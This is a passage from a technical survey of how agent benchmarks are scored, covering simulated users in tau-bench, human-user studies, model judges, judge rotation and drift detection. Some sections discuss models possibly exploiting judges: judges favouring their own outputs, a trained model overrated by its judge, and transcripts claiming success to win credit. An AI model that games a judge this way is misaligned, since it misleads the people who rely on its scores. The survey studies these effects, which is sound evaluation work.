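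Across ten models and six games with secret teams, a model's ratings for the two sides differed by more than 100 points in 37 of 60 cases, with a median difference of 190. Some of the difference comes from the rules, and He and colleagues measured that part by having every player move at random. Neither side then had an advantage in Resistance, but in Chameleon, where one player has to hide that it doesn't know the secret word, the rules alone gave that player a 200-point advantage. This advantage cancels when models are compared if every model plays each side equally often, but a model that is the Chameleon more often than the others gets an average that is too high.

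The roles in a conversation can also differ in difficulty. In SOTOPIA's antique chair scenario, the seller may have an easier task than the buyer, so a fair comparison requires each model to play both roles with the same partners.

Speaking order may also matter. In Zhou and colleagues' set-up, the first character always speaks first and the two then alternate. When GPT-4 played a buyer with a target of $454, it sometimes opened by offering that amount, which left it no room to bargain. Human players started at about $400 and often paid less than the target. A model that tends to open at its target would probably lose more points if it always had to make the first offer.

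SocialGym shuffles the seats in every episode. It calculated separate ratings from early and late seats, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93. When it split the data into earlier and later deals instead, the correlation was 0.88. Seat position therefore seems to have had little influence on the overall ranking. But this result averages over 18 games, including several where players move at the same time, so it doesn't rule out an effect in a two-person negotiation.

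## Simulated users in place of people

Unlike the partner models in social games, the simulated user in a customer service benchmark is not scored. Its role is to pursue the request in its instructions and explain it to the agent roughly as a customer would.

### How tau-bench scores a conversation

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent gets a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or reservations. The simulated user, originally GPT-4, gets private instructions and sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

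In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The policy allows a single return or exchange per order. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, so the agent should process the return. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's messages for both amounts. The agent scores 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise.

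The conversation can take any course, but this check only works if the instructions lead to a single correct outcome. If the instructions don't mention a payment method, for example, the simulated user may pick a different one in each run. Yao and colleagues therefore tested and rewrote the instructions repeatedly. They still traced 4 of 40 failures in one set of runs to typos or ambiguities in the instructions, which they then fixed.

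The successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), adds telecom tasks in which the user has tools too. The user might have to turn off airplane mode or reinsert a SIM card on a simulated phone, and the agent succeeds if the phone works at the end. When agents operated the phone themselves, working from a written description of the problem, GPT-4.1 solved 18 percentage points more tasks and o4-mini 25 points more, so having to work through a user accounts for much of the difficulty.

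### Users who stop early, stray or say too much

Barres and colleagues had annotators look for user errors in conversations where GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the user.

| Domain | Conversations | User errors | Errors that made the task impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

In one retail conversation, the agent asked for a final confirmation before changing an order. The simulated user confirmed and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the change. In an airline conversation, the simulated user was supposed to ask for a human if the outbound flight was unavailable, but agreed to look at other flights instead. The database check counts both as agent failures.

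If 13% of airline conversations are impossible to complete successfully, even a perfect agent would average about 87%. That wouldn't affect the ranking if every agent lost the same share, but the losses may depend on how an agent behaves. A simulated user who ends the conversation right after confirming lowers the score of an agent that asks for one last confirmation more than the score of an agent that has already acted.

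The simulated telecom users made fewer errors, which Barres and colleagues attribute to the simulated phone. The user can read its status bar instead of inferring from the instructions what the phone would show.

A simulated user can also make the task easier by giving its name, phone number and problem in the first message, which leaves the agent less to find out. Under the tau2-bench guidelines, the user should reveal information gradually and wait until the agent asks.

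### One agent, seven users

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) measured how much these errors matter. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the simulated user, running each of 375 tasks once with each of seven user models. The tasks came from the three tau2-bench domains and a newer banking domain. A judge model also checked whether the simulated user had followed every applicable instruction.

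| Simulated user | Agent's mean reward, four domains | Agent's reward, retail only | Episodes in which the user followed all instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.796 | 0.886 | 86% |
| Sonnet-4-6 | 0.784 | 0.851 | 78% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.779 | 0.860 | 61% |
| Gemma-31B | 0.737 | 0.763 | 85% |
| Gemma-26B | 0.720 | 0.728 | 76% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.720 | 0.719 | 75% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.644 | 0.588 | 60% |

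The mean reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 across the seven users. Some of this spread is due to chance, because there was only one run per task. But if all seven users were equally easy to work with, chance would typically spread the means over about 0.06 at most, much less than the observed 0.152. The differences among the top three users are small enough to be noise.

The most common user error, disclosing information too early, hardly affected the reward. It occurred in 480 cases, and the agent's success rate in those episodes was on average only 4 percentage points lower than in others with the same user and domain. GPT-5.5 would presumably have asked for the information anyway. When it succeeded with an over-disclosing user, it made about one fewer tool call on average for the same reward. A weaker agent that forgets to ask might benefit more from such a user, which would narrow the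 gap between strong and weak agents. The experiment used only one agent, so it can't test this.

Straying from the goal, which includes stopping early and accepting a wrong outcome, was rarer (134 cases) but was associated with a success rate 52 points lower. Some of that difference may come from failure causing the straying, since a user is more likely to give up when the agent is already failing.

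The judge also missed some errors. In telecom, a program can check whether the user carried out the required actions on the phone. It found 54 episodes with a missing action, and the judge had passed the user on every criterion in 23 of them.

The choice of user model matters less in some benchmarks. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which tests tool use, also swapped the user model while keeping GPT-5.5 as the agent. The agent's two scores had standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.4 points across users, compared with 5.3 points for the mean rewards above. Only 4 of 312 checked user responses were incorrect. The user may also have less influence in this benchmark, because an agent can go through a whole task without consulting it.

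### Four agents, three users

In *Rufus-Air*, a report on training an open model at Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested four models on tau2-bench, with three versions of Claude Sonnet as the simulated user. Each model attempted every task four times. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded. The version of Rufus-Air tested was earlier than the one released.

| Domain | Simulated user | Rufus-Air | Nemotron-3-Super | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 |
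|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Sonnet 4 | 74.0 | 78.5 | 69.5 | 65.0 |
| Airline | Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0 | 75.5 | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Airline | Sonnet 5 | 80.5 | 86.0 | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| Retail | Sonnet 4 | 69.1 | 68.2 | 57.0 | 68.4 |
| Retail | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.6 | 82.2 | 74.8 | 73.7 |
| Retail | Sonnet 5 | 86.6 | 86.4 | 80.7 | 75.7 |
| Telecom | Sonnet 4 | 84.4 | 62.1 | 31.8 | 33.3 |
| Telecom | Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4 | 57.5 | 25.7 | 28.9 |
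| Telecom | Sonnet 5 | 95.4 | 72.4 | 32.7 | 40.8 |

All four models did best in every domain with Sonnet 5 as the simulated user. The largest change was in retail, where GLM-4.5-Air scored 23.7 points higher with Sonnet 5 than with Sonnet 4. Newer simulated users did not always raise scores, since all four models did worse in telecom with Sonnet 4.5 than with Sonnet 4.

The models' order changed much less. Of the 18 pairs among the four models, six in each domain, 15 stayed in the same order with all three simulated users. In airline, Rufus-Air overtook Nemotron-3-Super with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user, but by only 0.5 points, or one episode in 200.

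The other two reversals are in retail, and Chang and colleagues don't discuss them. INTELLECT-3 came second with Sonnet 4 as the simulated user but last with Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5. With Sonnet 4, it led Nemotron-3-Super by only 0.2 points but GLM-4.5-Air by 11.4. With Sonnet 5, it was 5.0 points behind GLM-4.5-Air. This 16.4-point swing is about four times its standard error for these tasks, even if all the variation between episodes counts as run noise. Switching from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 5 raised GLM-4.5-Air's score by 23.7 points and INTELLECT-3's by only 7.3, so here the effect of the simulated user does depend on the model being tested.

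### People in the simulator's place

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) both recruited people to play the customers in tau-bench. Both kept the benchmark's automatic check and its instructions, though one study made small edits to the instructions.

| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou, Sun and colleagues |
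|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 40 in each of eight groups, 22 in a ninth | 451 |
| Countries | US, India, Kenya, Nigeria | US |
| Tasks | 18 retail | All 165 |
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Success with people | 45.2% (US participants) | 63.6% |
| Success with simulated users | 50.0% (GPT-4o as user) | Up to 77.8% (31 models as user) |

In the larger study, most general-purpose models simulating users made the agent look better than human users did. Four models trained to imitate users or human conversation made it look worse, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty following complex instructions.

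The transcripts suggest that simulated users are easier to serve because they write fuller messages. In one retail task, when the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same user, answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the person in eight. Overall, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

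Telling the simulator to behave more like a person didn't reliably help. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and express some uncertainty. The simulator became less polite, as intended, but it also expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people do, and the agent's success rates moved further from those it achieved with people.

The 4.8-point gap in the smaller study is harder to interpret. Seshadri and colleagues chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from zero to five successes in five simulated runs, so the simulated average was 50% by design. New simulated runs with altered prompts averaged between 46.7% and 55.6%, which means the choice of prompt can move the result by more than the gap between simulated users and people.

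They also report that simulation underestimates the agent on the hardest tasks, where the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants and never in the simulated runs. Part of this gap probably comes from how they picked the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, and the task would then count as one of the hardest.

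Success also differed between groups of people. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated average of 50.0% is close to the first rate but more than 10 points above the second. The gap between the two groups remained statistically significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, and it was wider among participants aged 55 and over (52.1% and 33.4%). Differences between the participants from India, Kenya, Nigeria and the US, all aged 18 to 34, were not significant.

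Participants in both studies were acting out someone else's wishes, so neither study measured how an agent does with real customers. A participant who overlooks a condition in the instructions fails the database check, whereas real customers have no instructions to misread. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues filtered out conversations with poor role-playing, which should reduce this problem. But in 71% of the conversations that failed the automatic check, the participant considered the task a success, so even a simulator that reproduced the 63.6% exactly would not measure how many customers leave satisfied.

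Simulated users that match human users on average may still produce different failures. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) therefore compares simulated and human conversations on tau2-bench case by case, including whether the user or the agent caused each failure and what kind of mistake the agent made.

### When a stable ranking is enough

A team choosing between agents can accept that scores shift with the simulated user, as long as it tests every agent with the same user model and instructions. In the Rufus-Air table, no lead above 11.4 points reversed when the user model changed. For smaller leads, it makes sense to repeat the comparison with a second user model, because INTELLECT-3 could look like a good choice for retail or the worst of the four, depending on the user model.

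A stable ranking doesn't help a reader who compares numbers from different papers. In the main results of Chang and colleagues, the final Rufus-Air scores 85.3% on retail and Qwen3.5 scores 62.6%. They measured the first figure with Sonnet 5 as the simulated user, but took the second from an NVIDIA report that doesn't name its user model. The 22.7-point difference is smaller than the 23.7 points that GLM-4.5-Air gained from a change of user alone. They warn that such comparisons need matching simulators.

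It also doesn't help a company decide whether an agent is good enough to use. If the company required at least 80% on retail, GLM-4.5-Air would pass with Sonnet 5 as the simulated user but fall 23 points short with Sonnet 4. The company couldn't tell from either score how the agent would perform with people.

It is also unclear whether rankings from simulated users hold for people, because both human studies used a single agent. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on websites, games and other projects. The simulator that behaved most like the original users was not the one that best recovered a reference ranking of agents. They also instructed a simulated user to favour one agent, which changed the agents' scores and ranks. They tested four existing methods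 for checking simulators, and none detected the favouritism.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks and reporting whether the ranking holds. Their study collected 495 human conversations for one agent. With that many for each of two agents with success rates near 64%, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 3 points if the conversations were independent, so the human check could confirm a 10-point lead but not a 2-point one.

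## The judge model and its version

A judge reads only the finished transcript, so it can't influence the conversation. Researchers can therefore replace the judge and score the same conversations again, which they can't do with a partner or a simulated user. This makes it fairly easy to measure how much a ranking depends on the judge.

### What a judge receives and returns

In SOTOPIA, the judge model gets the same instructions as human raters. It reads the episode and gives each character a whole-number score, with a written reason, on each of the seven dimensions. The goal completion score reduces up to 20 turns to one number from 0 to 10, and two careful readers could easily disagree over whether a partial success deserves a 6 or a 7.

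*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asks its judge narrower questions. Each of its 160 scenarios has three to five agents who hold different information, some of it confidential. In one, an HR agent has to help plan layoffs without revealing that an employee is on protected leave. The judge, GPT-5.2, receives a list of the facts that each agent holds and may share, along with a transcript that shows who could see each message. For each fact, it judges points such as whether the agent disclosed it and used the right channel. A program then turns these verdicts into scores. Anyone who doubts a verdict can check it against the transcript.

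Both kinds of judge can err in four ways. In the additive score model, a constant shift in a judge's scores is the judge's main effect, and a judge's preference for particular models is the interaction between model and judge.

| Problem | Example | Effect on the order of models |
|---|---|---|
| Random disagreement with itself | The same transcript gets a 7 today and a 6 tomorrow | Can reverse small gaps, but averages out over many episodes |
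| Constant shift | The judge scores every model a point lower than another judge would | None, if one judge scores all models |
| Preference for certain models or styles | Long replies earn an extra half point | Can reverse the order, however many episodes there are |
| Change after an update | The provider replaces the model behind the same name | Can reverse the order if different versions scored different models |

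Random disagreement is the easiest of the four problems to measure because it only requires the judge to score the same transcripts again. When the judge in MM-ToolSandBox did this, the success rates had a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. Measuring the other three problems requires comparing the judge with other judges, with people or with an earlier version of itself.

### GPT-4 and human raters in 2023

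Zhou and colleagues compared the scores of their judge, GPT-4, with human scores on 200 episodes. Several workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated each character without knowing whether a model or a person had played it. The table shows the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the average human scores.

| Dimension | Model players | Human players |
|---|---|---|
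| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Secrets | 0.22 | none reported |

A correlation of 0.71 means the two sets of scores share about half their variance (0.71² = 0.50). Even an ideal judge would not reach 1, because the human raters agreed only moderately with each other (0.503, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement).

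The 0.22 correlation for secrets probably has more than one cause. GPT-4 often gave characters higher scores than human raters did on secrets and social rules, so it may have missed some violations. Most characters also keep their secrets and score 0, so the scores vary little and a few disputed episodes can determine the correlation.

These correlations support using GPT-4 to tell good episodes from bad ones on goal completion, but they are weaker evidence that its rankings of models are reliable. Adding two points to every GPT-4 score would leave the correlations unchanged, so they can't be used to detect a constant shift. They could also stay fairly high if GPT-4 gave one particular model an extra half point, since most of the variation between episodes has other causes.

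The study also tested one specific version, gpt-4-0613. Later papers often cite it to justify judging with GPT-4o, which is a different model.

### What happens when researchers swap the judge

AMPO, the method that Yu and colleagues left out of their main comparison, trains a model to decide how much to reason before each utterance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, compared it with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, and had three judges score both. These are the goal scores on SOTOPIA-Hard:

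| Judge | GRPO | AMPO | AMPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.44 | 7.85 | 0.41 |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 7.00 | 7.31 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.44 | 8.58 | 0.14 |

AMPO scores highest with every judge. Scores differ far more between judges than between methods. Switching the judge from Claude to Llama raises GRPO's score by 1.44 points. If one paper had tested GRPO with the Llama judge and another AMPO with GPT-4o, GRPO would appear to lead by 0.59 points.

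The choice of judge affects the gaps between methods as well as the overall level of scores. AMPO's lead is only a third as large with Llama as with GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues think that Llama, as the weaker model, is worse at telling good performance from bad and tends to give high scores. They also warn that nobody had validated the two alternative judges against human ratings in SOTOPIA.

*LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) rejected a Llama-3.1 judge for a similar reason. Llama couldn't properly separate successful from unsuccessful conversations, so the paper kept GPT-4 as the judge. Its benchmark puts the same two characters through 40 episodes in a row, with a memory of earlier ones.

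GPT-4 instead overrated believability, mostly late in the chain, when the context had become very long. The benchmark measures whether models get worse over many episodes, so a judge that becomes more lenient along the way would hide part of the decline, even if it were equally lenient to all models.

Goel and Zhu therefore gave GPT-4 a checklist of eight failures, such as repeating sentences or ignoring the other character's questions, and deducted 5 of the 10 believability points for each one it found. A human annotator checked 50 of GPT-4's passes and 50 of its failures on each item. The annotator disagreed with 17 of the 50 failures for an abrupt or irrelevant beginning, and with 14 of the 50 passes for leaving promptly once both characters had reached their goals. The checklist corrects the leniency, but a single wrong verdict now changes a score by 5 points.

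In SOTOPIA-ToM, a second judge produced a similar but not identical ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro rescored 360 transcripts covering 12 combinations of a model and a prompting method, and its ranking of the combinations had a correlation of 0.92 with the first judge's. SOTOPIA-ToM describes the two rankings as identical, but with 12 combinations, a correlation of 0.92 means that the squared differences in rank add up to about 23. The sum would be at most 12 if no combination had moved more than one place, so at least one must have moved two places or more.

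Agreement also varied between the metrics. The rank correlation was 0.99 for whether agents shared the right facts, but 0.77 for whether they asked the right colleague for what they needed. YS and colleagues had two team members check the verdicts in 30 transcripts. The two checkers accepted 94.7% of the verdicts overall but only 82.1% of those on serious privacy violations, where GPT-5.2 sometimes counted the mention of a topic as a leak. They were reviewing GPT-5.2's verdicts instead of making their own, which tends to raise agreement.

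### A lead of 0.60 points or 0.09

Human ratings of Sotopia-RL show how a judge's preference can go unnoticed. When people replaced GPT-4o as the judge, Sotopia-RL's lead over Goal-RL, the version trained only on progress towards the goal, shrank from 0.60 points to 0.09. The full scores from Yu and colleagues show where the difference arose. The last row comes from a separate test of how varied the conversations were.

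| | SOTOPIA-π | Goal-RL | Sotopia-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's score | 6.84 | 7.21 | 7.81 |
| Human score | 5.41 | 5.80 | 5.89 |
| GPT-4o minus human | 1.43 | 1.41 | 1.92 |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.674 | 0.754 | 0.866 |
| Average words per utterance | 35.5 | 51.8 | 76.5 |

GPT-4o overrated SOTOPIA-π and Goal-RL by almost the same amount, about 1.4 points, which looks like a constant shift. It overrated Sotopia-RL by half a point more, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two leads.

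People and GPT-4o disagreed only about Sotopia-RL. People put Goal-RL 0.39 points ahead of SOTOPIA-π and GPT-4o put it 0.37 ahead, so a narrower range of human scores doesn't explain the disagreement. GPT-4o's scores still correlate best with human scores on Sotopia-RL. It was good at telling that method's better conversations from its worse ones, but it overrated nearly all of them.

Yu and colleagues argue that Sotopia-RL did not learn to exploit its judge, because it also won with four other judge models. But its lead over Goal-RL was between 0.56 and 0.90 points with all five models, several times its lead with human raters, so the models may well share a preference that people don't have.

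Length is one possible explanation, because Sotopia-RL's utterances contain about twice as many words as SOTOPIA-π's, and other studies have found that model judges favour long answers. But three methods are too few to separate the effect of length from that of everything else training changed. A direct test would shorten Sotopia-RL's utterances without changing what they offer or concede, then have the judges score both versions.

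Another possible cause is that GPT-4o also supplied the ratings used to derive Sotopia-RL's rewards. AMPO avoided this overlap by using Qwen2.5-72B for rewards during training and GPT-4o for the test. That prevents a model from learning one judge's particular habits, but not habits that both judges share.

### Rotating several judges

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, propose dividing the scoring among several judges. They first measured how much judges differ, using five models that each answered the tasks and judged all five. MT-Bench has 80 general questions with one follow-up each. MindEval has 50 scenarios in which the tested model gives ten turns of mental health support to a simulated patient. These are the average scores on MT-Bench, on a scale from 1 to 10:

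| Tested model | Judge: Qwen 2.5 7B | Judge: Llama 3.3 70B | Judge: GPT-5.2 | Judge: Gemini 3 Flash | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 | 8.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 | 8.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 | 7.86 |
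| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 | 7.13 |

Three judges put Gemini first, although Qwen has it tied with itself. Llama puts Claude first, and GPT-5.2 puts itself first.

Qwen ranked first with its own judge, but that judge gave all five models nearly the same score, between 7.87 and 8.02, with a margin of error of about 0.17 on each. The ranking looks like self-preference, and Zhu and colleagues interpret it that way, though a judge that can't distinguish the models will also overrate the weakest one. On MindEval, where the same judge did separate the models, it ranked Qwen last.

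GPT-5.2 is a clearer case because it scored itself 0.47 points above Gemini, while the other four judges all put Gemini ahead. Claude also favored itself on MindEval, giving itself 4.84 out of 5 against a panel average of 4.43 and scoring each of the other four models below the panel's average. This widened Claude's lead but didn't change its rank, because three other judges also put it first.

A judge's harshness can't be corrected with a fixed number, because it can change from one benchmark to another. Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but gave lower scores than the panel's average on MindEval.

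The next table shows the variance components, with the lowest and highest values among the five tested models.

| Source | MT-Bench (1 to 10) | MindEval (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 0.39–1.53 | 0.005–0.034 |
| Repeated generation | 0.00–0.27 | 0.002–0.100 |
| Judge | 0.34–0.95 | 0.13–0.52 |
| Residual | 0.56–1.49 | 0.06–0.21 |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that repeated sessions vary so little on MindEval because randomness averages out over ten turns. This explanation makes sense for a rating of empathy and safety across a whole session, but it may not hold for a negotiation, where a single careless offer can settle the result.

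If one judge scores one response to each question, the choice of judge accounts for more than 94% of the variance in a model's average. Averaging over the 80 questions of MT-Bench evens out the other sources of variance but not this one. The percentage applies to absolute scores, however, and part of the judge variance cancels when one judge scores all the models. The judge variance on MT-Bench averages 0.53 across the five models. In the table of average scores, about 0.32 of it comes from judges being harsh or lenient towards all models alike. The other 0.21 comes from judges favouring particular models, and only this part can change a ranking.

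CyclicJudge works in three steps:

1. Shuffle the scenarios, so that no judge ends up with all those on one theme.
2. Assign the judges in a fixed rotation (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 and so on), with one judge for each episode.
3. Average all the scores.

Each judge then scores an equal share of the episodes, so the judges' deviations from the panel's average cancel out. On SOTOPIA-Hard, which has 14 scenarios with five pairings in each, five judges could each score one pairing per scenario. This takes 70 judge calls, as many as with a single judge, and costs the same if the judge models are similarly priced. For a fair comparison, every tested model should have the same rotation of judges.

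Drawing a judge at random for each episode would work less well, because some judges would come up more often than others. With n scenarios and B judge calls per scenario, the variance that remains apart from the scenarios themselves is:

- **Random judge for each response:** [V(generation) + V(judge) + V(residual)] / (n × B)
- **All K judges on each response:** [K × V(generation) + V(residual)] / (n × B)
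- **Rotation:** [V(generation) + V(residual)] / (n × B)

Rotation removes the judge term, and it spreads the calls over more responses than having all five judges score each one. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect on rankings by drawing 5,000 samples from their MT-Bench data, with five judge calls per question. They counted how often the top model differed from that of the full panel:

| Method | Different top model |
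|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51.3% |
| Random judge for each response | 32.8% |
| All five judges on one response | 27.2% |
| Rotation | 20.0% |

A rate of 20% is still high, but the panel's top two models are only 0.03 points apart. On MindEval, where the models differ more, the winner changed in 20% of samples with a single judge and in none with the three other methods.

The calculation includes only judge calls, not the cost of producing responses. With five calls per scenario, rotation needs five responses, while the full panel needs only one. A long conversation between two models can cost more to produce than to judge, so a team that can afford only one episode per scenario would get a more precise score by having all five judges score it than by using one.

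Rotation also preserves any bias the judges share. Rotating the five judges that scored Sotopia-RL would have put it about 0.72 points ahead of Goal-RL, while human raters put it 0.09 ahead. If the panel includes the models being ranked, each model still judges itself part of the time. A simple check is to compare two models using only the other judges. On MT-Bench, this increases Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 from 0.03 to 0.16.

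### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

Switching to a newer judge model from the same company can change a comparison. Yu and colleagues used both GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o as judges. Behaviour cloning scored 6.76 with each, but Sotopia-RL scored 8.25 with GPT-4 and 7.81 with GPT-4o, so its lead fell from 1.49 points to 1.05. Some of that drop may be noise between runs.

In that experiment, the researchers knew which judge they were using. After an unannounced update, a drop in scores could mean a worse system or a stricter judge. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two with *anchors*, a fixed set of texts that people have already scored. The judge keeps rescoring the anchors between its normal tasks. The texts and their human scores never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores can only come from the judge.

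Deciding when a shift is large enough to matter is difficult. A common method runs a significance test at the 5% level after every new score. Each test has a small chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one grows as tests are added. In Li's experiments, this method raised an alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

Li instead treats each rescored anchor as a bet that the judge has changed. The account starts at 1 and grows when the gap moves in the predicted direction. If the judge is unchanged, the bets break even on average, and the chance that the account ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so analysts can check it as often as they like. With one rating scale and two accounts, one for a harsher judge and one for a more lenient one, a 5% limit on false alarms sets the threshold at 2 / 0.05 = 40.

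A second set of bets monitors the system's scores. If only this set raises an alarm, the method attributes the change to the system. If the bets on the anchors also raise an alarm, either earlier or within a set waiting period afterward, the method attributes the change to the judge, because a changed judge makes the system's scores unreliable. The waiting period matters because a stricter judge lowers both sets of scores. If the anchors come up too rarely, the system's alarm goes off first and the method wrongly attributes the change to the system.

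The method identified a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash as a change of judge in all 60 runs. It also correctly classified a stricter scoring prompt in 110 of 120 runs on rated chatbot answers and in all 240 runs on summaries. Changing the version shifted scores by only 0.03 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale, but a proportional shift on a ten-point scale would exceed Sotopia-RL's 0.20-point lead over GPT-4o.

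Li did not test the method on social episodes, and a benchmark that gains a new model every few months doesn't need a continuous alarm. Its maintainers can keep the old transcripts and rescore them. Suppose model A averaged 7.0 in March and model B averages 7.4 in September. If the September judge gives A's March transcripts an average of 7.5, the judge has become more lenient and B is no longer ahead. If the same judge then gives new conversations with A an average of 7.1, the 0.4 drop comes from the conversations, perhaps because of a new version of the partner, a change to A itself or chance.

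Rescoring only a small fixed set of anchor conversations takes fewer judge calls but can miss a change in the judge's preferences. If all the anchors are short conversations from older models, rescoring them won't show that the new judge rewards long replies when the old one didn't.

### Judge scores and verified outcomes

More judges, or people, can show that a judge is unusual, but they all work from an impression of the conversation. A verified outcome provides a separate check. HICO-Bench has both, and 36% of the conversations that its judge rated 8 or higher failed verification. The two measures also disagree about which of these models is better:

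| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's goal rating (0 to 10) | 9.61 | 9.54 |
| Verified success | 52% | 82.5% |

The models have about equal ratings, with Luna slightly ahead, but Gemini leads by 30.5 percentage points in verified success.

Such a gap can arise because a transcript contains claims of success as well as evidence of it. A judge may give credit for a claim, whereas a program that checks the final state ignores it. The AMPO team looked for conversations in which a model announced that it had completed its goal, congratulated both sides or opened by saying that they had already reached a consensus. They found no sign that AMPO's scores depended on such tricks.

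In SocialGym, judge scores and game ratings correlated at 0.98, which seems to contradict HICO-Bench. But the judge saw the outcomes of the games, so it could give high scores to the winners without assessing how well they had played. The ten models also differ greatly in ability, which makes a high correlation more likely. A stricter test would remove the result and the final moves from each transcript, then check whether the judge's scores still follow the ratings.

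Verified outcomes can't replace judges everywhere, because a program can check whether a refund went through but not whether a friendship survived an argument. SOTOPIA-ToM compromises by having the judge decide many small questions of fact and a program do the scoring.

### Why ranks are fragile near the ceiling

Most HICO-Bench scores are near the maximum, and Luna leads by 0.07. A model would gain that much by scoring 10 instead of 9 in seven more conversations out of every hundred. A slight preference for Luna's style by the judge would be enough to cause this difference.

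Statistical significance does little to guard against a judge that scores near the ceiling, because those scores also vary less. On MT-Bench, the Gemini judge gave the top three models between 9.62 and 9.88, with margins of error of 0.06 to 0.12. The GPT-5.2 judge gave the same models between 7.91 and 8.67 and ranked them in a different order. The Gemini judge's scores are precise, but they leave little room to distinguish between good answers.

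Harder scenarios can restore some of that room. In LIFELONG-SOTOPIA, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 had nearly perfect goal scores once they received short summaries of earlier episodes instead of full transcripts. Goel and Zhu then wrote five scenarios that depend on remembering past events, such as a friend's reluctance to drive on an earlier trip. People kept their high scores, while the averages of the four models with summaries fell to between 6.6 and 6.9. The new scenarios revealed a gap between people and models that the easier ones had hidden, but they didn't establish an order among the models, whose averages lie within 0.3 points of each other, with standard deviations of about 0.5.

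## The wording of prompts

A judge's scores also depend on how its instructions are phrased. The behavior of the models in the conversation depends on phrasing too, because they are given their character, rules and goal only through text. Researchers could word each text in many ways, but most benchmarks use just one version.

| Text | Reader | A choice its author has to make |
|---|---|---|
| Character description | Player | Full sentences or a list of traits |
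| Rules | Player | Call the selfish move "defect" or "exploit" |
| Goal | Player | Tell the model to collect points, or leave the aim open |
| Remembered history | Player | Earlier rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without totals |
| Judge's rubric | Judge | Ask whether a reply is "understandable" or "clear and easy to comprehend" |

As with judges, a different wording can change the order only if it affects some models more than others.

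### Rewording and framing

A rewording keeps the task the same. Messing counts two prompts as equivalent only if they share the task or rubric, the benchmark content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the method of scoring. The two rubric questions in the table come from *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), in which Subasic, Levert and colleagues asked annotators whether pairs of such prompts required the same task. The average rating was 76 out of 100, so even careful paraphrases didn't seem perfectly equivalent to the annotators. A deliberately stricter rubric, like the one Li used to imitate a changed judge, sets a different task.

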